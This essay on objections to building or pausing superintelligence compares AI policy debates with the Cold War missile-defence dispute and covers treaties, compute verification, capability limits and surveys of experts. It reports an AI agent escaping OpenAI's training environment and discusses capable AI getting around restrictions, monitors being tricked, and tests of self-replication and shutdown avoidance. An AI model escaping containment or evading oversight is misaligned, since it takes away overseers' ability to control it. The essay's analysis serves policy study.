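A superintelligence might have interests of its own. Degroot argues in *Alignment Cuts Both Ways* (2026) that AI should serve human needs but that humanity should also align itself with the needs of AI. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza made a stricter argument in 2020. They wrote that people who create a being that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should not design it to value itself too little or to be content with serving them.

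Better control strengthens this objection. The powers Aguirre lists include changing the AI's goals and shutting it down. Using them on something like a person would be a grave wrong, though it harms nobody to use them on a calculator. A developer who answers Yudkowsky and Soares by building a perfectly obedient superintelligence may therefore have enslaved something like a person.

The usual reply is that nobody knows whether an AI can feel or want anything, and that today's models talk about feelings because people do. That is a reason for doubt, but it doesn't rule out suffering. If there is a 1 per cent chance that a certain model can suffer and a company runs a million copies, most likely no one suffers, but there is a 1 per cent chance that a million beings do. A better reply is that engineers might be able to build a very capable machine that has no experiences. This objection would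 no longer apply if they could do that and could tell that they had succeeded, but at present they have no agreed test.

Critics sometimes combine several of these objections. Rowson (2026), in *AGI*, calls AGI philosophically incoherent, extremely risky and the wrong priority. He finds it ironic that people hope to teach AI to choose the right goals after choosing the wrong goal for AI. His objection to the goal is about desirability, so it would still apply if alignment were solved. The charge of incoherence is harder to reconcile with the charge of risk. Rowson can make both, but he needs to describe AGI clearly enough for people to build it and be afraid of it.

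### What the Statement of 2025 asks for

The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The Statement has 71,390 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety, which organised an earlier statement on extinction, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians from left and right.

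The condition about safety is meant for people who think nobody could control a superintelligence. It requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build one safely, not just that a safe method exists. It would not be met if hurried companies ignored a perfect method, or if a brilliant proof convinced only half of the field.

The condition about public support would let people refuse even a safe, controllable superintelligence, for any reason or none. Such a system could still make most people's work worthless, and the Statement's introduction lists economic obsolescence and the loss of dignity among its concerns. The Future of Life Institute complains that companies are pursuing the technology without broad public consent, which would be a fair complaint even if the companies were sure to succeed safely.

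But consent doesn't prove that something is good. A majority could vote for a superintelligence that harmed a minority, and any AI systems that matter morally would have no vote. Public support can also change with the news. Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64 per cent agreed with the Statement and 5 per cent supported the status quo. A cure for a common cancer might reverse those figures without making superintelligence any easier to control.

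Because both conditions must hold before the ban can be lifted, people can sign for either reason alone. A computer scientist who cares only about control can sign alongside a bishop who cares only about dignity. The two would disagree about lifting the ban if scientists agreed that superintelligence could be controlled but the public still opposed it. Nothing in the text requires lifting the ban even when both conditions hold, so someone who thinks superintelligence would always be wrong can sign too. So can someone who thinks it is impossible, as long as a ban would do little harm.

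### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient.

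In the formula's terms, they want to hold back b until c is high enough. They accept the control objection as a reason to wait, whereas the Statement would also make companies wait for public support. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but the post doesn't say how society would decide, where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

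OpenAI has at least slowed its work out of caution. According to Constantin, an AI agent broke out of the closed environment where the company was training it, and in September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time. Faisal reports that on the day of the proposal Amodei said Anthropic would delay training its next models by at least six weeks. A six-week pause is far short of never building superintelligence, but both companies accepted delays while competing in a race.

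Their proposed measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model gave each word that actually came next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ", which is open to Brock's complaint about treating intelligence as an amount. The complaint is more damaging here than it was to the idea of superintelligence, because a limit has to be set at a specific number.

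Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But perplexity describes a model after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning trains it to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could obey a limit on perplexity and keep improving its models in the second stage. Kaplan calls perplexity an excellent research tool but says a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

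Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* uses models that anyone can download to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. If the best models would otherwise gain 10 points a year on a broad index of capability, models with fixed perplexity would still gain about 5, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 7.5. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models. If it does, a limit would give researchers more time to work on control, but capability would keep improving.

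Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI is capable of from the power people give it. They would limit that power through familiar precautions such as restricted permissions, monitoring and emergency switches.

| | Statement of 2025 | Altman and Brockman | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to restrict | Building any superintelligence | How far AI exceeds people | What people let AI do |
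| When to relax | After scientific consensus and public support | After a company shows that its safeguards are sufficient | As AI proves reliable in each use |
| Main weakness | Nobody has said how to measure consensus | Perplexity misses part of what models can do | A capable AI may get around the restrictions |

The agent that escaped in September got out of an environment that people had built to contain it, which is evidence for the weakness in the last column. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI found out and stopped, as a careful operator of any dangerous machine would. They also worry that treating AI as too dangerous to share would leave a few companies in control of it. Altman and Brockman's proposal doesn't remove that worry, because the companies that stayed within the limits would still own the most capable machines.

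## Objections to pausing AI: unenforceable, or harmful if enforced

People who want to pause AI development say their goal is to keep everyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which was one of the conditions in the Statement of 2025. Critics raise the same two objections to a pause. Some say it would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Others say an effective pause would cause deaths or give someone far too much power.

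### What a pause would require

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for MIRI. The United States and China would lead the treaty and press other countries to join. The paper estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

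According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), people understand the dangers of AI too poorly for a treaty to ban dangerous AI directly, which would be ideal, so inspectors would look for large training runs instead. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. The draft treaty prohibits runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

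The treaty would also ban research into more capable AI, because better algorithms would let a small, legal training run produce what only a large one can produce now.

Nobody knows where the limit should be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above 10²⁵ operations. Two other proposals would allow up to 10²⁷, a thousand times the MIRI limit.

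### Cheating, hidden data centres and better algorithms

The most common feasibility objection is that other countries would cheat or never join. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) notes that US Vice President JD Vance, when asked about a pause, wondered whether China would pause too. Wagman (2026) replies in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that the two countries don't need trust if each can be confident that the other is constrained. That confidence depends on verification.

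*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known ones and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is feasible because TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only ASML makes the machines that print them. As a last resort, governments could halt production.

Inspectors could monitor known chips in person and with cameras, and researchers are developing less intrusive methods. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes a way to recognise training from readings that chips already provide, even when their owner tries to disguise it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a method based on the electrical current that a chip draws. As a last resort, inspectors could cut the power. All of these measures require that someone has first found the data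 centre.

Finding hidden chips is the hardest task, and it gets harder as the sites get smaller. The last column of the table assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of an H100's maximum.

| Chips at a hidden site | What an observer would see | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment on a fairly small building | 3 days |
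| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 29 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. Combining methods would help. If satellites, electricity records and informants each had an independent one-in-two chance of exposing a site, only one site in eight would escape all three. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips have no traceable owner.

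Small sites could evade a pause, as the objection says, but the pause could still work because a small site may not be able to build anything very dangerous. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. With the methods of that time, someone who spent ten months secretly reaching 10²⁴ operations would probably have had a weaker model than DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download.

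Better algorithms would shrink that margin. Scher and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, 1,000 chips could do the work of 10,000 after about two years, and 100 chips could after about four.

The ban on research is meant to slow the fall in the number of chips required, but it is also hard to enforce. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. No known method could find every site that small. Of 28 possible methods, Scher thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective against secret projects. Only some tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, and he guesses that making the research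 illegal would cut the effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If it fell to 10 per cent and progress slowed in proportion, the tenfold fall in required chips would take about 21 years instead of two.

That is a reasonable answer while people do most of the research. It gets weaker as AI takes over that work, because a secret project would then need only chips, not human researchers whom the threat of prison might deter.

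Verification also can't by itself stop a country that is caught violating a pause. Scher and colleagues would start with diplomacy and sanctions, but would allow governments to go further to disrupt a project. Disrupting a project could be very dangerous if the country has nuclear weapons.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped make the risks of superintelligence widely known, now warns that avoiding it would also do harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day. If a safe superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a ten-year pause would result in about 620 million preventable deaths.

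Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by ending ageing. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

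This is an argument against a permanent ban, but most supporters of a pause want to build superintelligence later or at least leave the option open. Bostrom therefore also asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. In his simplest model the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ − m₁)⁻¹(m₀ + r)]

where p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the logarithm is zero or negative, the best choice is to launch at once. For a starting risk of 50 per cent, the formula gives these results:

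| Yearly reduction in risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting saves too few people to make up for those who die in the meantime if safety research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast. In more detailed versions of his model, Bostrom assumes that safety research would go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely. He therefore often favours an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", in which developers build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

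Scher and colleagues want to pause much earlier, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Both arguments are plausible, so a pause that starts when it would help safety research most may be very hard to enforce.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's model counts only people alive today and ignores what they want. Most people, he says, do not want to take a large risk of extinction in return for a very long life. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he has set future generations aside and that his results don't amount to a policy. But if future people count, extinction is far worse than the deaths in the table imply, and a delay of a few decades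 is easier to justify.

Defenders of a pause can also argue that it need not stop medical progress. The MIRI treaty would let people keep using existing models and would exempt specialised AI, such as software for self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty would still mean giving up some useful AI and would hurt industry and financial markets.

### Power for the enforcers, or a lead for the cheats

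Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, two of which concern enforcement. A body strong enough to stop AI research everywhere might push the world towards totalitarianism, and it could keep the ban in place long after the danger had passed. Scher and colleagues reply that a world without the treaty is more likely to end in tyranny, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon. But someone who thinks nobody can build one would see the treaty as creating new surveillance powers to prevent something that can't happen.

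The other danger is that honest countries would stop while cheats continued. Suppose a secret project is two years behind the leaders and works at a fifth of their speed. If the leaders stop, it overtakes them after ten years. Defenders of a pause reply that cheats would be limited to small data centres, since inspectors would check any training on large ones for unfamiliar algorithms. This would slow a secret project, but even a slow one could become dangerous over a pause of several decades.

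The objections that a pause "will leak" and that it "will create a global tyranny" contradict each other if the first means that inspectors can't stop anyone and the second means that nobody can escape them. Bostrom avoids the contradiction by applying the objections to different levels of enforcement. A partly effective pause could also both leak and lead to tyranny.

| Enforcement | Who keeps developing AI | Power of the enforcers |
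|---|---|---|
| Loose | Any country or company that wants to | Small |
| Partial | Well-hidden projects, mostly run by governments | Large over people who obey the rules |
| Tight | Almost nobody | Large over everyone |

Enforcing a pause could be intrusive and still fail, because surveillance works best on people who can't hide from it. A government could read every message that its own AI researchers send and still not find a data centre inside a foreign army base. Scher admits that bad actors could use some of his methods for political repression.

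Other combinations are harder to defend. A critic who says that China will build superintelligence anyway can't also assume that a pause would deprive the world of its cures for decades. The critic would have to say that China would keep the cures to itself or that its AI would go wrong.

### What better AI does to each argument

As AI improves, people have more to lose whether or not it is paused. Delaying a system that could cure most diseases would do more harm than delaying a weaker one, but the stronger system might also be able to kill everyone.

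As training gets cheaper, a pause becomes harder to enforce and more intrusive. If home computers could eventually train dangerous models, inspectors would have to monitor those computers too. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. They therefore argue for starting a pause soon, while dangerous training still needs specialised chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that whistleblowers and records of who has held each chip could still help if developers spread training across many small sites.

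Better AI could also make monitoring less intrusive. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only violations, so human inspectors would not see the company's trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that nobody could trick the system and that it was not helping violators. Supporters want a pause partly because nobody can yet be that sure about AI systems.

### The Manchester Compact

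On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will reach during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for it. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and incidents. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. AI should be a force for good, which includes keeping it away from bad actors.

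The announcement doesn't mention a pause, a limit on computing power or penalties, so the objections about lost cures and global tyranny hardly apply to it. But there are good reasons to doubt that it would achieve its goal. Governments could all agree to the first guardrail without anyone knowing how to meet it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), Britain's own AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in today's safety methods, and nobody can yet show reliably that the same methods would work on more powerful systems.

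In Britain, some of the pressure on Burnham is over whether a dedicated AI law should wait for an international agreement. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants the agreement first, while facing calls in Parliament for stronger oversight at home. People who want the law first can share Burnham's goal and still raise a feasibility objection, because they doubt that waiting for other governments is the best way to reach it.

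The American position was already discouraging before Burnham spoke. The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) on 2 October. At the White House that week, six American technology companies had signed a one-page safety agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that the agreement states no consequences for companies that ignore it, and that safety advocates did not consider it enforceable. They could make the same objection to the Compact unless its final text includes penalties.

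Burnham's central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI. If the AI Security Institute concluded that nobody could control the next generation of models, the principle would forbid companies to build them. Governments would then need a way to enforce that ban, and the objections to a pause would apply to the Compact too.

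## Why the two judgments move together, and how to ask about them separately

People can hold either objection without the other, but in the dispute over missile defence the two have usually gone together. Spinardi observes that opponents tend to question whether missile defence is feasible, while supporters tend to call it technically possible, at least to a useful degree.

He also calls this a simplification, because the Huntsville engineers, who wanted interceptors on the ground, and the Star Warriors, who wanted them in space, thought little of each other's designs. Wanting a shield didn't make people believe in every proposal for one, but each camp did believe in the design it wanted to build, so the same pattern held within each camp. One Huntsville veteran said frankly of the SDI office, "Naturally we would think they're biased towards space," since his side thought it should have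 had more of the money.

Weak evidence leaves a lot of room for such preferences. A single flight test cost around $100 million when Spinardi wrote in 2009, and nobody has ever had to stop a real nuclear attack. Henry Cooper, a former director of SDI, called it an "undeniable scientific fact" that the technology for an orbiting interceptor had been mature in 1991. His evidence was Clementine, a 1994 space probe that carried parts designed for the interceptor. Clementine photographed the moon, but that didn't show that the interceptor could hit a missile, and a computer fault kept the probe from going on to an asteroid. General James Abrahamson, SDI's first director, relied on even less evidence when he doubted that anything was technically impossible for a country that could "produce miracles".

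### What physicists thought in 1986

The Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, paid a polling firm to survey physicists about it. The firm interviewed 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society by telephone for about 25 minutes each. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* (1986) reports the results.

| Question | Result |
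|---|---|
| Could SDI defend the whole population? | Two-thirds thought it improbable |
| Could the Soviet Union counter a system that worked against its present weapons? | Yes 83%, no 11% |
| Is SDI a step in the wrong direction? | Yes 54%, no 29% |
| Should the United States deploy it? | No 62%, yes 23% |
| Should the United States test it? | No 49%, yes 43% |
| Should basic laboratory research go on? | Yes 77%, no 21% |

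Most physicists doubted the shield and most opposed it, as Spinardi's observation would suggest. But more thought a defence of missile silos could work than thought it couldn't, and more approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine and the Stealth bomber. Forty-seven per cent approved of Reagan's general performance and 50 per cent disapproved. Dislike of the president or of weapons therefore can't explain much of their doubt about the shield or their opposition to it.

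The American public leaned the other way on both questions. In a CBS News/*New York Times* poll in January 1985, 62 per cent said a Star Wars system could work and 23 per cent said it could not. Other polls tended to find that a slight majority thought it was a good idea.

None of the poll questions reported in Physics Today asked the physicists whether they would want the shield if it worked. Calling SDI "a step in the wrong direction" is a judgement on the whole programme, including its chance of success. A physicist who badly wanted a shield but gave it a 1 per cent chance of working could sensibly give that answer, as could one who thought a working shield would start a war, and the poll counted them together.

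### The boycott

By 13 May 1986, 3,700 university faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had pledged not to do research for SDI. At the University of Illinois, where one of the petitions began, 53 of the 73 physicists on the faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, according to Physics Today.

Rebecca Slayton's *Discursive Choices* studies the boycott as a social movement whose members crossed the boundary between science and politics. They spoke as scientists while taking the political step of refusing research money. Slayton argues that how they chose to speak helped them challenge the military's role in university research, but also kept them within identities that existing institutions could accept.

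The scientists publicly gave both kinds of reason. The Los Angeles Times' *700 Scientists Call for End to Research on ‘Star Wars’* (1985) reports an appeal whose leaders called the programme both naive and "militarily foolhardy". A later letter was meant for staff at industrial and national laboratories, who could hardly refuse SDI money without resigning. It said that making nuclear weapons obsolete was "not feasible in the foreseeable future", and that a partial defence, the more limited goal, would escalate the arms race. These claims are consistent because they concern different goals.

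Supporters mixed their reasons too. A committee of about 90 scientists in favour of SDI told a Senate subcommittee that opposing the programme so early was "unscientific and unwise", and that defending people from nuclear attack made good moral sense.

### How an opinion about value can change an opinion about fact

Psychologists have found a similar link in surveys, where people who think a technology is risky usually also think it does little good. The actual risks and benefits of technologies should instead be unrelated or rise together, since people rarely put up with something that is both dangerous and useless.

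Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people judge both the risk and the benefit of something from their general feeling about it. If so, the two judgments should be more closely linked when people have little time to think. The researchers asked 54 Australian students to rate 23 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power plants, first for risk and then for benefit, or the reverse. About half of the students had roughly five seconds for each rating. On a scale where −1 means that the two ratings always move in opposite directions and 0 means that they are unrelated, the average student scored −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference barely large enough to report.

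Their second experiment tested whether changing one judgment would change the other. More than 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of three technologies on a ten-point scale, read a paragraph about each that covered only its risks or only its benefits, and rated them again. Those who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although the paragraph had not mentioned any benefits. Only half of the paragraphs changed the rating they were aimed at in the intended direction. When one did, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time and the opposite way 23 per cent of the time.

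*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated this experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The table shows the change in the rating that the paragraph did not discuss, again out of ten.

| What people read about the technology | Rating it did not discuss | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Its risks are high | Benefits | −1.01 |
| Its risks are low | Benefits | +0.74 |
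| Its benefits are high | Risks | −0.62 |
| Its benefits are low | Risks | −0.14 |

The original theory predicted that the last figure would be positive. Hearing that a technology is dangerous made people think it less useful, but hearing that it is not much use did not make them think it more dangerous. If critics of large projects respond similarly, a desirability objection is more likely to produce a feasibility objection than the reverse. That comparison is doubtful because benefit is not the same as feasibility. Nuclear power stations work, for example, but people still disagree about how much good they do. Efendic and colleagues also point out that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the link. People may reason their way to it.

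Liu and Ditto (2013) argued in *What Dilemma?* that people avoid moral conflict by adjusting their beliefs about consequences to fit what they already think is right. One example was the trolley problem in which pushing a large man off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save several people. Participants who thought it was wrong to push him also thought he was less likely to stop the trolley. They could have said that pushing him would work but was still wrong, yet many also doubted that it would work.

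Liu and Ditto also surveyed 1,567 visitors to a website about morality on capital punishment, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’* reports that the more strongly people believed condom education was wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were.

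People might call the death penalty wrong only because they think it doesn't deter anyone. To test whether moral opinions also influence factual ones, Liu, Wojcik and Ditto had people read an essay arguing that capital punishment was right or wrong in itself, without mentioning its effects. They report in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* that readers of the essay against it became more opposed to the death penalty on principle, and also came to think it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Readers of the other essay moved the opposite way on all these points. This is good evidence that a moral opinion can change a factual one, at least among people with no special knowledge of the facts.

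The political scientist Robert Jervis had noticed the same habit among people who do have special knowledge. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he discussed the dispute over banning nuclear tests. Supporters of a ban generally believed that the tests endangered health, would not lead to much better weapons, and increased international tension. Opponents generally disagreed with all three claims. But the effect of fallout on health doesn't depend on how much a physicist can learn from an explosion. Someone who judged the three questions separately would probably find that at least one answer counted against their own side.

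### Innocent explanations

A critic who makes both objections may have reasoned well, because one fact can support both. If decoys are much cheaper than the interceptors needed to deal with them, the shield will fail, and the Soviet Union can also join an arms race cheaply. A physicist who learns this should become more pessimistic about both whether the shield would work and whether it would be good if it did. Distrust can work the same way. Someone who thinks an AI company is careless has reason to expect its products to be unreliable and the company to misuse the ones that work.

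Opponents and supporters may also have different goals in mind. Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden of the SDI office complained in 1986 that physicists persistently misunderstood the programme as an attempt at a "perfect defense", when its managers wanted a better way to deter war. If opponents judge the shield by Reagan's speech and supporters judge it by Worden's aim, they can disagree about whether it will work and both be right.

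The two judgments can look closely linked in public debate even when they are almost unrelated among experts as a whole, because some combinations of views make people more likely to speak out. Suppose that, of 1,000 experts, 500 doubt that a project will work and 500 think its success would be bad. If the two opinions are unrelated, 250 experts hold both objections, 250 hold neither, and 250 hold each objection alone. Suppose also that 100 experts with both objections campaign against the project and 100 with neither campaign for it, but only 10 from each of the other two groups speak out. The public then hears from 110 experts who doubt that the project will work, and 100 of them (91 per cent) also think its success would be bad. Among all 500 experts who doubt that it will work, only 50 per cent think so.

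A second survey in 1986 suggests how strong such selection can be. William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences who lived in the United States. He called SDI "doomed to failure" in his first sentence and made it clear that he would use the answers to lobby Congress. Of the 530 people who replied, 461 were against SDI and 20 were for it, a ratio of 23 to 1, compared with about 2 to 1 in the random telephone poll. Academy members may have been more hostile to SDI than other physicists, but people who supported it also had little reason to answer Shurcliff's letter.

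Another reason for scientists to lead with technical doubts is that audiences may dismiss their political objections. Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner who supported SDI, wrote that scientists' political opinions deserved no more respect than those of doctors or lawyers. A physicist who had both objections and expected this response would naturally talk about lasers and decoys and leave the arms race to others. The physicist would not be lying, but listeners might wrongly conclude that better lasers would remove the opposition. Schlafly's own claim that the United States could build whatever it made up its mind to build was not a scientific opinion either.

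Parnas tried to avoid the problem by keeping politics out of his essays, but McCarthy still accused his colleagues of exaggerating their expertise for a political cause. Motives are hard to prove from the outside. It is easier to ask people about each judgment in a way that keeps them from substituting one answer for the other.

### Asking when AI will arrive, and how good it would be

Surveys of AI researchers have used this approach. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. In another question, they asked researchers to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely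 bad.

Because of that assumption, researchers can say whether such machines would be good or bad regardless of whether they expect them in ten years or in several centuries. About 68 per cent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. A single question about whether they were for or against AI would not have shown this. The 2047 date matters less now because AI has improved so much since 2023, but the design is still useful.

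The 1986 pollsters could have asked physicists two questions. What is the chance that SDI will produce a shield that stops 99 per cent of Soviet warheads? If it did, would the United States be safer? A physicist who wanted a shield and one who feared it would have given the same answer to the first question and opposite answers to the second.

Even when people are asked to assume success, their judgment of whether it would be good can depend on when they expect it. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2030 imagines today's companies and governments in charge of it, while someone who expects it in 2200 may imagine wiser ones and so judge the same AI more favorably. A survey could reduce this problem by stating the date and who owns the AI. People may also adjust their second answer to keep it consistent with their first. Asking half of the sample about desirability first, and the other half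 about feasibility first, would show whether the order matters.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI

Surveys record disagreements but don't resolve them. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024) recruited 11 people worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 sceptics. They defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

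| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

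The first row does not fit the pattern that Spinardi found in missile defence. Both groups thought that very capable AI was feasible this century, so they had no need to argue about whether anyone could build it. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond human ability, whether it would develop goals that led to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

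The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median pair of opponents disagreed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to this question to reduce that gap to about 21.5, or by roughly 5 per cent.

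No single question could do much better, because people's present estimates already allow for what they expect to find out. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a worried participant who puts the risk at 25 per cent and sees a 20 per cent chance of some reassuring event. The estimate falls to 6.2 per cent if the event happens and rises to 29.7 per cent if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25 per cent. Only a result that someone thinks unlikely can move their estimate far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* adds that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

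Questions about near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not good ones for changing minds. AI's mathematical successes of 2026 refuted many feasibility objections, but by these participants' own account, such progress would be weak evidence about catastrophe. The agent that escaped from OpenAI's training environment in September 2026 is closer to the evidence that both groups wanted, though escaping is much easier than surviving and spreading.

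Arguing had little effect on the participants' estimates. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI, not anything the sceptics had said. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main problem. One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Giving weight to peers' views could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as evidence.

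Scientists who try adversarial collaboration in their own fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that someone's beliefs had shifted and 24 per cent that nobody's had, while 41 per cent gave more complicated answers. But they could run experiments on the question that divided them, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

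### Two questions for any critic

Most people who meet a critic can't organise an eight-week project, but they can ask what result would show that the proposal works, and whether the critic would then support it.

A good answer to the first question names something that could happen soon and that the critic doesn't control. A critic of missile defence might ask for a test in which interceptors destroy several warheads at once, among decoys of a design the defenders haven't seen, on a day they didn't choose. Someone who doubts that AI can do original mathematics might choose an unsolved problem and write down the date. Choosing in advance matters because, after a success, it is easy to decide that the problem was never very hard.

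Some critics will say that no result would convince them. They may be stubborn, or they may have a respectable reason, as Parnas did when he argued that only a nuclear war could fully test the missile shield's software. In such cases, it makes sense to ask how much confidence the project needs and what would increase that confidence. A deterrent that only has to leave an attacker unsure requires much less confidence than a shield meant to replace nuclear weapons.

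If the answer to the second question is yes, the objection is about feasibility, and the critic has made a promise others can hold them to. But if the result can't be achieved, the critic will never have to keep that promise. McNamara said the country would gladly pay for an impenetrable shield, though he never expected anyone to offer one. It is more revealing to ask about partial success, such as a shield that stops 30 per cent of an attack or an AI that does a job well nine times out of ten.

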